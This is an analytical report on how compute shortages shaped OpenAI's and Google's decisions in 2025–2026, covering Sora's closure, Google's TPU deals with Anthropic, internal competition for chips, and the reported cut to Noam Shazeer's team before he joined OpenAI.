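Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarizes an interview in which Brockman described the choice in similar terms. He said a fixed compute budget had forced OpenAI to rank its projects harshly. The top two were a personal assistant and an AI agent that could solve difficult problems at work, and the company didn't have enough compute to fully support even those. The summary is not wholly reliable, since it also reports that Sora survived with its compute moved elsewhere, which contradicts OpenAI's announcement.

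The loss of Disney's money gives some idea of how much OpenAI valued the chips. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, $1 billion would rent about 10,000 Nvidia chips for a year. OpenAI was meanwhile raising another $10 billion from investors, bringing its latest funding round to more than $120 billion. It could replace Disney's investment far more easily than it could find a large block of chips at short notice.

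Closing Sora did not free all of its chips at once. OpenAI planned to end app and web access on April 26 but keep the developer service open until September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Altman told staff about the decision, according to the reports, which do not name everyone who took part in it.

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, left OpenAI in April, according to eWeek's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026). The timing suggests his departure was connected to the shutdown but doesn't establish that compute was his reason. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had shut down his team's main product, taken away the chips that ran it, and redirected the team's research to robots, and any of those changes might make a researcher want to leave.

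## Late 2025 to May 2026: Google sells computing power while its researchers wait

While OpenAI was closing products to free chips, Google was promising more and more of its own chips to Anthropic, which competes with both companies. On October 23, 2025, Anthropic, which had used TPUs for several years, announced that it planned to use up to one million of them. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), it valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected "well over a gigawatt" of capacity to come online in 2026. A Google Cloud press release (2025) confirms these figures, though one million is a maximum, not a firm order. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* described the deal as Google reserving a significant share of its future TPUs for an outside lab.

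AI companies usually measure such deals by the electrical power the chips need. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a million TPUs need somewhat more than a gigawatt, each chip uses a little over a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking.

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic announced a larger deal with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google make TPUs, for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic (2026) called it the company's most significant compute commitment to date and said it needed the capacity to keep up with customers. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic will get part of the capacity through Google's cloud and part as TPUs from Broadcom, according to Google Cloud (2026). In May, Anthropic said the agreement was for 5 gigawatts.

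Google also agreed in April to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web reported that Google would also provide five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years, including up to a million of its seventh-generation TPUs.

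These figures probably overlap. In its May article on the TPU shortage, The Next Web counted those five gigawatts, a separate 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom from 2027, and one gigawatt in 2026, for a total of 9.5. Anthropic's own list of its compute deals from the same month includes a single 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom. The 3.5 gigawatts are therefore most likely part of the five, and the million chips appear to be the ones from October 2025. According to the companies' own pages, Google had promised Anthropic more than one gigawatt for 2026 and about five more from 2027 on. At about a kilowatt per chip, five gigawatts could power nearly five million TPUs, but newer chips tend to draw more electricity, so the actual number is probably lower.

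### The shortage in Alphabet's results

On April 29, 2026, Alphabet reported that first-quarter cloud revenue had grown 63% in a year to $20 billion. The cloud backlog, which is work customers have contracted for but Google hasn't yet recorded as revenue, had nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed the increase to demand for business AI products and to a new kind of sale, in which Google delivers TPUs to customers' own data centers.

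It is unclear how much of the increase came from Anthropic. Particle's news digest *Anthropic Secures SpaceX Supercomputer Access* mentions a report of a $200 billion agreement with Google Cloud, which would account for most of the increase. But neither company's announcements include that figure, and the companies announced the April agreement six days after the quarter ended.

Ashkenazi expected just over half of the backlog to become revenue within 24 months. That is at least $231 billion, or about $29 billion a quarter on average, compared with $20 billion in the quarter just ended. As a rough guide, Google had to deliver an average of over 40% more per quarter than in that quarter to meet its existing commitments, even without new customers or more chips for its researchers.

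On the call, an analyst asked Pichai how Google decides who gets capacity when there isn't enough. He put DeepMind's frontier models first, as he would again in October. "Obviously, we are compute constrained in the near term," he said, adding that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. Paying customers were waiting too, so Google wasn't simply serving them before its researchers.

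Others at Google had used stronger language. In February the lead of its AI Studio, a service for developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. Even at 1% a day, the gap would grow nearly 38-fold in a year, so the guess is better evidence of alarm than of the gap's size.

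Alphabet sets its spending by adding up demand from its own businesses and from cloud customers, Ashkenazi explained in March in remarks published by Alphabet. In February it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. It raised that range by $5 billion in April, only to cover investment related to Intersect, an energy and data-center developer it had just bought, so the change probably did little for the supply of chips. Alphabet raised its plan by a larger amount in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. By October it expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

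| Results published | Capital spending in the quarter | Spending plan for 2026 | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $35.7 billion | $180–190 billion | $462 billion |
| July 2026 | $44.9 billion | $195–205 billion | $514 billion |
| October 2026 | $51.4 billion | about $200 billion | $567.7 billion |

The October backlog figure, from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), covers Alphabet as a whole. Quarterly spending rose by 44% over these three reports, about twice as fast as the backlog. But in July Pichai told investors that Google was still "supply-constrained", according to Alphabet's transcript of the call (2026).

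### How researchers compete for TPUs

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google's AI researchers were competing for TPUs with one another, with Google's products and with paying customers. The Star published the full article as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Current and former employees said that chips go mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini. Access therefore affects which projects researchers choose and which leaders they align themselves with.

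Until 2023, when Google merged its Google Brain and DeepMind labs, each Brain researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some borrowed those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Models were also smaller, so a researcher could do a meaningful project with a modest share of the chips. Someone with an unusual idea needed credits and a few willing colleagues, but didn't have to convince the company's leaders that the idea mattered.

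Google still has a pool of chips for individual researchers, but it shrinks whenever the company is training a large model, according to Andrew Dai, a former researcher in Google's AI lab. He said researchers who want more compute now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those easier to support.

Researchers can also lose computing power they were promised. In 2024, Dai said, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. A hypothetical team running 20 experiments a month would lose 60 during a three-month pause. Shazeer estimated that 2% of even a brilliant researcher's best ideas work. At that rate, the team would miss about one success. Researchers who abandoned their projects presumably lost more.

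### Andrew Dai and Ioannis Antonoglou

In the summer of 2025 Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after discussing it with colleagues he quickly concluded that Google would not give him enough compute. He left and founded Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning for industries such as architecture and robotics. Bloomberg doesn't mention Google turning down a formal request, so Dai may have been judging his chances from what he had seen happen to other projects.

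Ioannis Antonoglou had ample compute while working on AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. He later helped build Gemini and came to think that Google was giving too little compute to *post-training*, the stages that follow pretraining. He and his colleague Misha Laskin thought that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was the next frontier, but they weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 (Fortune, 2026) and founded Reflection AI.

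Antonoglou was already working on Google's top project, so his complaint was about how Google divided compute within Gemini. Dai's project was entirely outside the main line of research. In both cases, a shortage of chips is hard to separate from a disagreement about what is worth researching, as it was with Jerry Tworek at OpenAI.

Antonoglou left more than nine months before Anthropic's million-TPU deal, and Dai had his idea a few months before it, so the big agreements of 2025 and 2026 can't explain why Antonoglou left or why Dai first despaired of getting chips. Google had been renting TPUs to Anthropic on a smaller scale for years, which may have made things somewhat worse for the two researchers. Gemini's need for chips is a better explanation, and Dai largely said so himself. He told Bloomberg that the top labs feel they must build the best coding model because "no one wants to be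 second to AGI", meaning AI that performs on par with humans. If Google had sold less to Anthropic, it might well have given the spare chips to Gemini.

### Why founders trust rented chips more

Several founders said their access to compute improved when they left Google, even though a startup has far less money. They mainly meant that they had more control over it. A founder who signs a one-year contract for a block of chips knows how many will be available throughout the year and can plan a long experiment around them. "No one's going to take it away from you," Dai told Bloomberg. A founder can also buy from several suppliers and change the research plan without asking anyone.

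Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, said Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and, she said, has obtained about as much compute as Google had offered. She said that at Google she had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

That funding would rent a useful number of chips, but far fewer than a frontier lab has. Based on figures in Fortune (2026), SpaceX's two big rental deals in 2026 work out at about $3,800 a month per chip for Anthropic and $8,400 for Google. If Ricursive spent all its funding at those prices, it could rent about 3,300 to 7,300 chips for a year. That is plenty for testing a new method, but it would not pay for many frontier training runs, as Shazeer's Character.AI had found when it gave up competing on pretraining.

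A startup that rents chips doesn't have to worry about a manager taking them away, but it can still lose them if its money runs out or the price rises at renewal. The founders' argument works best for a project that needs a moderate number of chips for a predictable period, as Dai's seems to have done. Someone who needs the largest training runs has little choice but to persuade a big company to provide the chips.

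### Google's reasons for selling

Google's cloud division made an operating profit of $6.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier and 32.9% of its revenue. Pichai told investors that selling TPUs also brings economies of scale, which help Google invest in the next generation of hardware. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes one million or five million, so outside buyers lower the cost of each chip that DeepMind uses.

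Cloud profits cover only part of Google's expansion, though. They came to about 18% of Alphabet's capital spending in the first quarter and about 22% in the third. These percentages somewhat understate the contribution, because depreciation of existing equipment has already been subtracted from operating profit. Even so, Google's advertising and consumer businesses earned about six times as much in the first quarter, and Alphabet builds a good part of the new hardware for cloud customers. The company's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to minus $9.1 billion in the third. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares.

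Long contracts may help Google more than the profits do, because it can order more chips, memory and electricity with less risk when customers have already committed to paying for the capacity. Rijo reported that by October Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, covering chips, servers, electricity and other things. Alphabet would find it hard to justify that sum on forecasts alone.

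Google also owns part of Anthropic. The April investment could bring its total commitment to about $43 billion, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic's models take customers from Gemini, Google recovers some of the loss through its shares and Anthropic's payments for chips. Anthropic can use some of Google's cash to make those payments, which then count as Google's cloud revenue. Increases in the value of Google's stake can also raise Alphabet's reported profit. Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of other income in the first quarter, mostly from unrealized gains on stakes in private companies, a category that includes Anthropic.

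### What the sales cost Google's research

Google's researchers lose the use of a TPU as soon as it starts training Claude, while the extra capacity that customers' contracts help finance may arrive two or three years later. A researcher who was short of chips in the spring of 2026 could easily leave before then.

Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors." He thought a speculative project was in a tough position when competing with a paying customer. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had said earlier in the year that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a large enough scale, according to The Next Web.

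Selling TPUs also hurts morale. CNBC reported in August that researchers were frustrated by their limited access to TPUs while Google sold them to rivals such as Anthropic. The Decoder noted that Google's own researchers are expected to beat Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reported that cloud revenue had just grown 82% in a year. People may accept a small allocation more readily when the chips go to a colleague's project than to a competitor, although none of these reports measures how many researchers feel that way.

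Nobody outside Google can say how many more chips its researchers would have had if it had sold fewer. Google would probably have built less without Anthropic's orders, and it would also have wanted any chips it kept for Search, the Gemini app and the next big training run. The case against selling is therefore strongest for 2026, when Google was delivering on its first big Anthropic deal and could do little to increase supply. It is weaker for 2027 and later, because Google had time to build for those contracts.

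Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending compute to the most important priorities and that it balanced current customers' and users' needs against long-term research, but it gave no numbers. On a call with investors in July, its executives repeated that frontier AI comes first when Google allocates TPUs, according to a summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Dai's complaint is compatible with that priority, because a Gemini training run is also frontier AI development. Pichai announced on the same call that Google had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4.

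### Limits on Meta and a rental from SpaceX

By June the shortage was affecting some of Google's largest customers. Google capped Meta's use of Gemini and restricted several other clients less severely, according to Constantin. Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta was moving some of that work to Muse Spark, a newer in-house model. Google and Meta declined to comment.

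Google's limits on Meta suggest that paying customers may not always be safe from cuts. But Meta was buying the use of Google's models, while Anthropic had reserved capacity to run its own models. The reports also don't establish that Google gave Meta less than Meta had contracted for. Google may just have refused to sell more.

Google was also renting chips from SpaceX, which disclosed the deal in a regulatory filing on June 5. Google's payments of $920 million a month run through June 2029 and total about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips are in data centers belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI business. SpaceX was to phase them in through September at a reduced fee, and Google could terminate the deal if they were not all available by September 30, according to Techzine's *Google to pay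 SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

Google was supplying TPUs to one competitor while renting Nvidia chips from another. SpaceX had spare chips in 2026, while Google had already promised much of its own capacity and could not build more in time. Google's executives acknowledged in July that such rentals were expensive in the short run but said they were worth it to serve large customers. Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic does in its own SpaceX deal. The chips Google rents may be newer, or Google may have had less room to bargain.

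The rental is small compared with Google's commitments to Anthropic. SpaceX's first data center, Colossus 1, has about 220,000 Nvidia chips and about 300 megawatts of capacity, so 110,000 similar chips would need roughly 150 megawatts. Anthropic was due to get more than 1,000 megawatts of TPU capacity from Google in 2026 alone.

Google described the SpaceX chips as "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. The chips could help researchers only indirectly, by taking over work that would otherwise occupy TPUs. They also came too late for anyone short of chips in the spring. Outside capacity started to come online only at the end of the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), more than three months after Shazeer left.

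## June 2026: the cut to Shazeer's team and his departure

Two news reports describe Google taking computing power away from researchers under Noam Shazeer shortly before he left. Bloomberg published the first on June 24, 2026, a week after he announced he was joining OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal published the second on October 9.

### What Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported

Bloomberg's article was mainly about two other researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who planned to leave Google for Anthropic. According to a Chinese summary, 智东西's *曝谷歌再失两员大将，Gemini核心AI研究员要跳槽Anthropic* (2026), two unnamed people told Bloomberg that shortly before Shazeer announced his move, Google had reassigned the computing power used by one of his projects to a Google DeepMind team in London. Google reportedly wanted to improve collaboration between teams and streamline its pretraining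 work.

This appears to be the earliest published account of the cut, but it was easy to miss. *Дослідники штучного інтелекту продовжують залишати Google* (Сизов, 2026) and *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (The Next Web, 2026) summarized the Bloomberg article without mentioning London.

Clark and colleagues reported in the Journal that Shazeer sent a note to one of his teams saying that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favor of another project. He left "shortly thereafter", they wrote. Their article, which covers the wider scramble for compute, opens with this episode. According to the article, even the $2.7 billion deal that brought him back to Google didn't guarantee him the computing resources he wanted.

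| | Bloomberg, June 24 | Wall Street Journal, October 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two unnamed people | A note from Shazeer to a team |
| Who lost compute | One of his projects | One of his teams |
| Who gained it | A DeepMind team in London | Another project |
| Stated purpose | Better collaboration, streamlined pretraining | To favor the other project |
| Timing | Shortly before he announced his move | Shortly before he left |

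### Whether they describe the same cut

The two reports probably describe the same cut, although neither outlet is known to have said so. In both, a group under Shazeer loses compute to another group inside Google just before he leaves for OpenAI. Two separate losses of this kind within a short time are possible but less likely. The details are also consistent, since the London team could have been working on what the Journal called "another project".

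The two accounts don't match exactly. Bloomberg's sources described the project's computing power going to London, which could mean all of it, while the Journal described a cut, which might have left the team with some chips. Shazeer also had more than one team, and a reorganization of pretraining could have taken chips from several of them, so the two outlets might be describing different parts of the same reorganization.

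Even if both reports describe the same event, they may not confirm it independently, because the same people could have talked to both outlets. The note suggests that Shazeer regarded the change as a cut, or at least presented it to his staff as one, and it is better evidence of this than anonymous recollection. Bloomberg's sources said who received the chips and why. A company's management would want to give that kind of reason, and people who lost their chips might have described the decision differently.

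Consolidating pretraining can make sense for a company even when it hurts one team. Suppose two teams have 1,000 chips each, and each is preparing a training run of 30,000 chip-days, which would take 30 days. If the company gives all 2,000 chips to one team, that team finishes in 15 days, and the company no longer tests the same data and settings twice. The team that receives the chips would call this consolidation and the team that loses them would call it a cut, so we can infer little from the difference in wording between the two reports.

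This argument depends on the two teams doing similar work. If Shazeer's project was testing a different way of building models, Google may have stopped a separate line of research rather than a duplicate. Neither report is known to establish whether the teams' work was similar.

Google had used the same argument to start Gemini, and Shazeer had publicly agreed with the general principle about a month before he left. He could still have thought Google was giving the pooled chips to the wrong project.

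A London location is weak evidence that an old rivalry between DeepMind and Google Brain played a part. DeepMind began in London, and Shazeer had worked at Google Brain before the two labs merged, but neither Bloomberg's sources nor the Journal is known to have blamed the merger.

### What is still unknown

Neither report is known to give the size of the cut. A team could lose a tenth of its chips and continue by dropping its weakest experiments, but if it lost all of them, it would have to stop or find more elsewhere.

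The date of the cut is also missing. "Shortly" could mean a few days or a couple of months. Senior researchers rarely change companies quickly, so Shazeer may already have been talking to OpenAI when Google moved the chips. Or the cut may have prompted him to start talking to OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell which came first without the dates of the cut and his first serious conversation with OpenAI.

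Neither outlet is known to have named the project that lost the chips. Google's reported aim of streamlining pretraining suggests that the project involved pretraining, but it could have been part of the next Gemini model or an experiment with something different. The cut would have hurt Shazeer's standing more if the chips were for the next Gemini, since he was one of its three leaders. If they were for an experiment, the cut would be more like what happened to Andrew Dai and other Google researchers whose ideas lay outside the main plan.

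Who made the decision is also unknown. According to the Journal, Shazeer told the team that Google had cut their compute, which suggests that the decision wasn't his. As a co-lead of Gemini, he may still have had a say in the discussions that led to it.

It is unclear whether Shazeer objected to the cut. The closest thing to evidence is the Journal's remark that he didn't get the resources he wanted, but that is the reporters' description rather than a quoted complaint. The note doesn't show whether he objected, because a manager has to tell a team that its budget has shrunk whether or not he agrees with the decision.

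Google, OpenAI and Shazeer do not appear to have commented publicly on the cut, so everything known about it comes from Bloomberg's two sources and the Journal's reporting on the note.

### The announcement on June 17

Shazeer announced his move in a post on X. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* reported that he did so on Wednesday, which was June 17, while Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* gives the date as June 18. Time zones probably explain the difference. Each X post's ID number encodes when it was posted, and the number in Сизов's link to the announcement corresponds to about 8:15 p.m. in New York on June 17, when it was already June 18 in London and Beijing.

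Shazeer wrote that it had been "a difficult decision to move on" and that he was proud of the team at Google and what they had built, according to Quartz (2026). He gave no reason for leaving and did not mention compute. Six days later, Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, noted that Shazeer still hadn't explained his decision publicly.

His last day at Google is uncertain. The Standard reported that the timing was unclear, while Quartz wrote the next day as though he had already left. The Journal's "shortly thereafter" is therefore even vaguer, since it could refer to the announcement or to his last day.

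OpenAI's Sam Altman immediately shared the post. He wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI's founding, and that it had taken only ten years and was worth the wait, according to 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, welcomed Shazeer as head of architecture research. Chen credited Shazeer's research on the Transformer, mixture of experts and efficient decoding (ways for a trained model to produce text with less computation) with laying the technical foundations of modern AI.

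An AI model's architecture is the design of its network. It determines, for example, how the model relates each word to the others and how many of its parameters it uses for each word. Shazeer did his best-known research on architecture, so the job suits him. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, similarly described his new work as research into ways to build models.

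The job also needs a lot of compute. Researchers who change a model's architecture substantially usually have to pretrain a new model to find out whether the change helps, since the old model's parameters were learned for a different design. They can start with small models, but small tests can mislead, as Shazeer's own papers showed, so they eventually need large ones. Shazeer would therefore need chips at OpenAI for much the same purpose as in the project Google had just taken chips from.

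The number of chips OpenAI offered Shazeer is unknown. Neither company disclosed the terms of his move or his start date, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. OpenAI was also short of chips, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had found that an important title there doesn't guarantee compute.

### John Jumper's exit

Two days after Shazeer announced his departure, John Jumper announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Jumper led the development of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for that work. He had been at the company for nearly nine years and planned to take time off before starting his new job. Both companies confirmed the move,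 Search Engine Journal reported.

Hassabis publicly thanked Jumper for an "extraordinary partnership", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher*. Jumper credited Hassabis with taking a chance on him by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate.

Nothing published links Jumper's exit to the cut to Shazeer's team. Jumper worked on AI for science, not on pretraining, and he chose a different employer from Shazeer's. The two departures were treated as one story mainly because they happened so close together.

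### The fall in Alphabet's shares

On Monday, June 22, Alphabet shares fell between 5% and 6%. The Next Web put the loss in market value at more than $245 billion and attributed it to Jumper's exit alone. investingLive's *The market increasingly thinks that Google is losing the AI race again* (2026) attributed the fall to the loss of both Jumper and Shazeer.

The departures probably contributed to the fall, but investors had other worries too. Search Engine Journal noted that market reports also linked it to concerns about AI spending. Alphabet had announced a large sale of new shares that month, and Fortune ran a headline at about the same time about markets tumbling worldwide over the Federal Reserve's plans. The $245 billion fall was about 90 times what Google had reportedly paid in the deal that brought Shazeer back, and investors are unlikely to have valued two researchers that highly.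 They may have taken the exits as a sign that Google was falling behind its rivals.

Shazeer's announcement seems to have had little effect on the share price on its own. He posted it after the stock market closed on Wednesday, and Search Engine Journal reported that the shares held up over the following days. Those days included only one trading day, because American exchanges closed on Friday for Juneteenth. Investors may have needed more time to react, or Jumper's exit may have led them to take Shazeer's more seriously.

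Most of the fall in Alphabet's shares, from $404 to $345 according to investingLive, came before that Monday. If the shares lost about 5.5% on Monday, they started the day at around $365, after roughly two-thirds of the fall. They were at about the same level on June 24, when they closed at $345.29, according to 智东西.

### Two more departures and Google's response

On the same day, June 24, Bloomberg reported that Adler and Pritzel planned to leave. Adler had worked at DeepMind for more than seven years, first on AlphaFold and later on several versions of Gemini and on AI for writing code. Pritzel had been there for almost twelve years and worked on pretraining, the area that Google was reportedly trying to streamline. Neither 智东西 nor The Next Web links his exit to that reorganization, and it isn't clear whether his team gained or lost any chips in it.

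A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company remained confident about its position in the market for AI talent, according to 智东西. The spokesperson pointed to Hassabis's comments in Cannes earlier that week that many people were moving between all the leading labs, that Google had won its fair share of the best of them, and that it had the largest and broadest research team of any lab. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the quoted comments addressed compute. The Next Web reported that Google did not comment, which may mean only that it wouldn't discuss the two men.

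Hassabis was right that people were moving between labs. In the same week, Nvidia hired the team behind the startup Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who is listed first on the Transformer paper. Barret Zoph, who had written a paper on sparse models with Shazeer, left OpenAI as Shazeer was about to join. But none of the moves Axios listed that week was to Google.

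## Why Shazeer left: computing power and the other explanations

Shazeer gave no reason for leaving when he announced his move in June 2026, and he does not appear to have explained it publicly since. Any account of his motives is therefore an inference from what was happening around him and from the reasons other Google researchers have given for leaving.

An explanation may account for only part of the move. The cut to his team's computing power, for example, might explain why Shazeer left in June but not why he chose OpenAI over Anthropic or a new startup.

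### The case for the cut

Google's chips, called TPUs, were probably one of its main attractions for Shazeer. Semafor called access to them one of the industry's most compelling recruiting tools for researchers who want to train frontier models. OpenAI could offer shares before a stock-market listing, and a younger company usually has fewer layers of approval. If Google's chips had been making up for OpenAI's advantages, losing some of the chips could have persuaded him to leave even if computing power wasn't his biggest complaint.

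The evidence fits this account well. Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal both put the cut shortly before his exit. Shazeer told the team about it himself, so he thought it was worth mentioning. The Journal also reported that he had wanted computing resources that Google didn't give him, which suggests that someone had told its reporters he was dissatisfied. His new job in architecture research depends on large training runs.

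A month before Shazeer announced his move, the Bloomberg article that The Star carried described Google's researchers competing for chips, so reporters didn't invent the shortage afterwards to explain his resignation.

Shazeer's rank makes the cut more significant. Junior researchers at Google expect to lose chips now and then, but Shazeer was one of Gemini's three leaders, and Google had paid billions in the deal that brought him back. He could reasonably have expected the company to protect his projects. After it took chips from one of them, he had reason to doubt that it would protect the next.

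### How much the timing proves

Some cuts will come just before a resignation by coincidence. Suppose 60 senior researchers leave a company, 12 because of a cut to their team's chips and 48 for other reasons. If teams lose chips about once every six months, a third of the 48, or 16, will also have had a cut in their last two months. Cuts would then have caused 12 of the 28 resignations that followed one, or 43%. If teams lose chips only once every two years, 4 of the 48 would have had a recent cut by coincidence, and cuts would have caused 12 of the 16 resignations that followed one, or 75%.

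The assumption that cuts cause one in five exits is arbitrary, and a different assumption would change both percentages. But the frequency of cuts clearly matters a lot, and nobody outside Google knows how often Shazeer's teams lost chips. CNBC's source said priorities could shift with little notice, according to The Decoder, so cuts may be fairly common. Reporters are also much more likely to hear and write about a cut when a star researcher leaves soon afterwards.

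Recruitment also takes time. The Information reported on June 17 that OpenAI had told its staff that day that Shazeer was joining. The article appeared at 8:09 p.m. New York time, apparently a few minutes before Shazeer's own post, and he had already accepted the job by then. Altman had wanted to work with him for ten years, so OpenAI did not need to wait for a compute cut before approaching him.

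The timing of the cut complicates the compute explanation. A cut a few days before the announcement would look more suspicious than one two months earlier, but it would be less likely to have started the move, because Shazeer could hardly have negotiated a senior job at a rival in a few days. It could still have persuaded him to accept an offer he was already considering. If he had accepted before the cut, Google might have moved the chips because it knew or suspected that he was leaving.

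Shazeer's history also counts somewhat against compute as his main motive. When he left Google in 2021, he gave up its data centers for a startup, so something else mattered more to him then. In 2026 he moved to another company whose researchers were competing for chips. A researcher cares more about his own share than about the company's total, so compute could still explain the move if OpenAI promised his team a large and stable allocation, but no report describes such a promise.

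### Chips or influence

Shazeer may have minded losing influence more than losing chips. To take computing power from a co-lead's project, someone at Google had to decide that another project mattered more, then persuade or overrule him. Bloomberg reported that the chips went to a London team as part of an effort to streamline pretraining. Some control over pretraining may have moved with them, although neither outlet is known to have reported that.

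If Shazeer's problem was a shortage of chips, Google could have found more at a price it could easily afford. If he had lost an argument about how to build Gemini, extra chips for one team would not have restored his influence over the main project. The cut would then be a result of the disagreement that made him leave. It is similarly hard to separate the two explanations for Jerry Tworek's exit from OpenAI, since his request for compute was tied to a dispute with the chief scientist over research directions.

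No evidence has come out that Google overruled Shazeer on other matters in the same months, such as the design of the next Gemini or who reported to whom. Such evidence would favor the explanation that he left because he had lost influence.

### Shares in OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares later in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Employees who receive shares before a listing can make a lot of money if public investors value the company more highly. Axios considered this a financial advantage over companies such as Google, whose shares already trade publicly. Fortune noted that such shares can make early employees billionaires.

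Nolan (2026) interviewed three current DeepMind employees and one former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They listed the race to join labs before they went public among several causes of the departures. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one said.

This probably applies less to Shazeer than to most of his colleagues. The 2024 deal paid Character.AI's founders an estimated $750 million to $1 billion, according to *Noam Shazeer Leaves Google to Join OpenAI* (Particle.news, 2026). If the lower figure covers both founders and they split it equally, Shazeer received $375 million before tax. A $50 million grant would add 13% to that, but it would multiply the wealth of an engineer with $1 million about fiftyfold.

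Rich people change jobs for money, and OpenAI may have offered far more than $50 million. But staying at Google had also paid well. Alphabet's stock was up 108% over the previous twelve months even on the day it tumbled in June, according to Asianet Newsable. The prospect of a listing helps explain why someone would move in mid-2026 rather than a year later, but not why Shazeer preferred OpenAI to Anthropic.

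### The job in architecture research

At Google, Shazeer co-led a family of models that the company was putting into many of its products. At OpenAI he leads research into model design, a narrower job but closer to the work that made him famous. Patel introduced Shazeer on his podcast as the inventor or co-inventor of all the main architectures and techniques behind modern language models, including the Transformer, mixture of experts, and Mesh TensorFlow, which is software for spreading a large model across many chips.

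Someone with that record could easily prefer research to managing part of a competition with rival products. Mark Chen's welcome post, which 虎嗅网 translated into Chinese, also praised Shazeer's commitment to building AGI and how deeply he thinks about ways to do it. That praise may reflect long conversations about research, though people are usually generous in welcome posts.

Shazeer's title is fairly weak evidence of why he moved, because OpenAI would have given a recruit of his standing an impressive title whatever his reasons. According to Koray Kavukcuoglu, Shazeer had also concentrated on models at Google, so he didn't obviously need to leave to do this kind of research.

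The new job and the cut are hard to separate as explanations. An offer to lead architecture research is much more attractive if it comes with a large block of chips, and Shazeer might have needed to leave if Google would no longer give him the chips for that research. The two explanations differ over whether he would have left without the cut. If the job attracted him for its own sake, he would have left anyway.

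### Google's bureaucracy and caution

虎嗅网 blamed Google's bureaucracy. It argued that the company's many layers and competing departments had frustrated Shazeer since 2021, when Google wouldn't release his chatbot. After he returned, it reported, conversational AI products still needed reviews by several departments, and each new version took months, far longer than the industry average. OpenAI releases a technology quickly once it seems feasible, which would suit someone who wants to get AI to users soon.

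Reports about Google in general support some of this. The Decoder, summarizing CNBC's reporting, lists bureaucracy among the reasons DeepMind's researchers find younger companies more appealing. Asianet Newsable reported that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, competing internal efforts and a lack of focus had hampered Google's work on coding tools. Gemini's coding features were spread across several products under different brands.

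An earlier case involved NotebookLM, a Google product that summarizes documents and can turn them into podcasts. Woo reported in *Google's AI Efforts Marred by Turf Disputes*, citing four people with knowledge of the matter, that before the launch the team building it had clashed with the division that runs Gmail and Google Docs.

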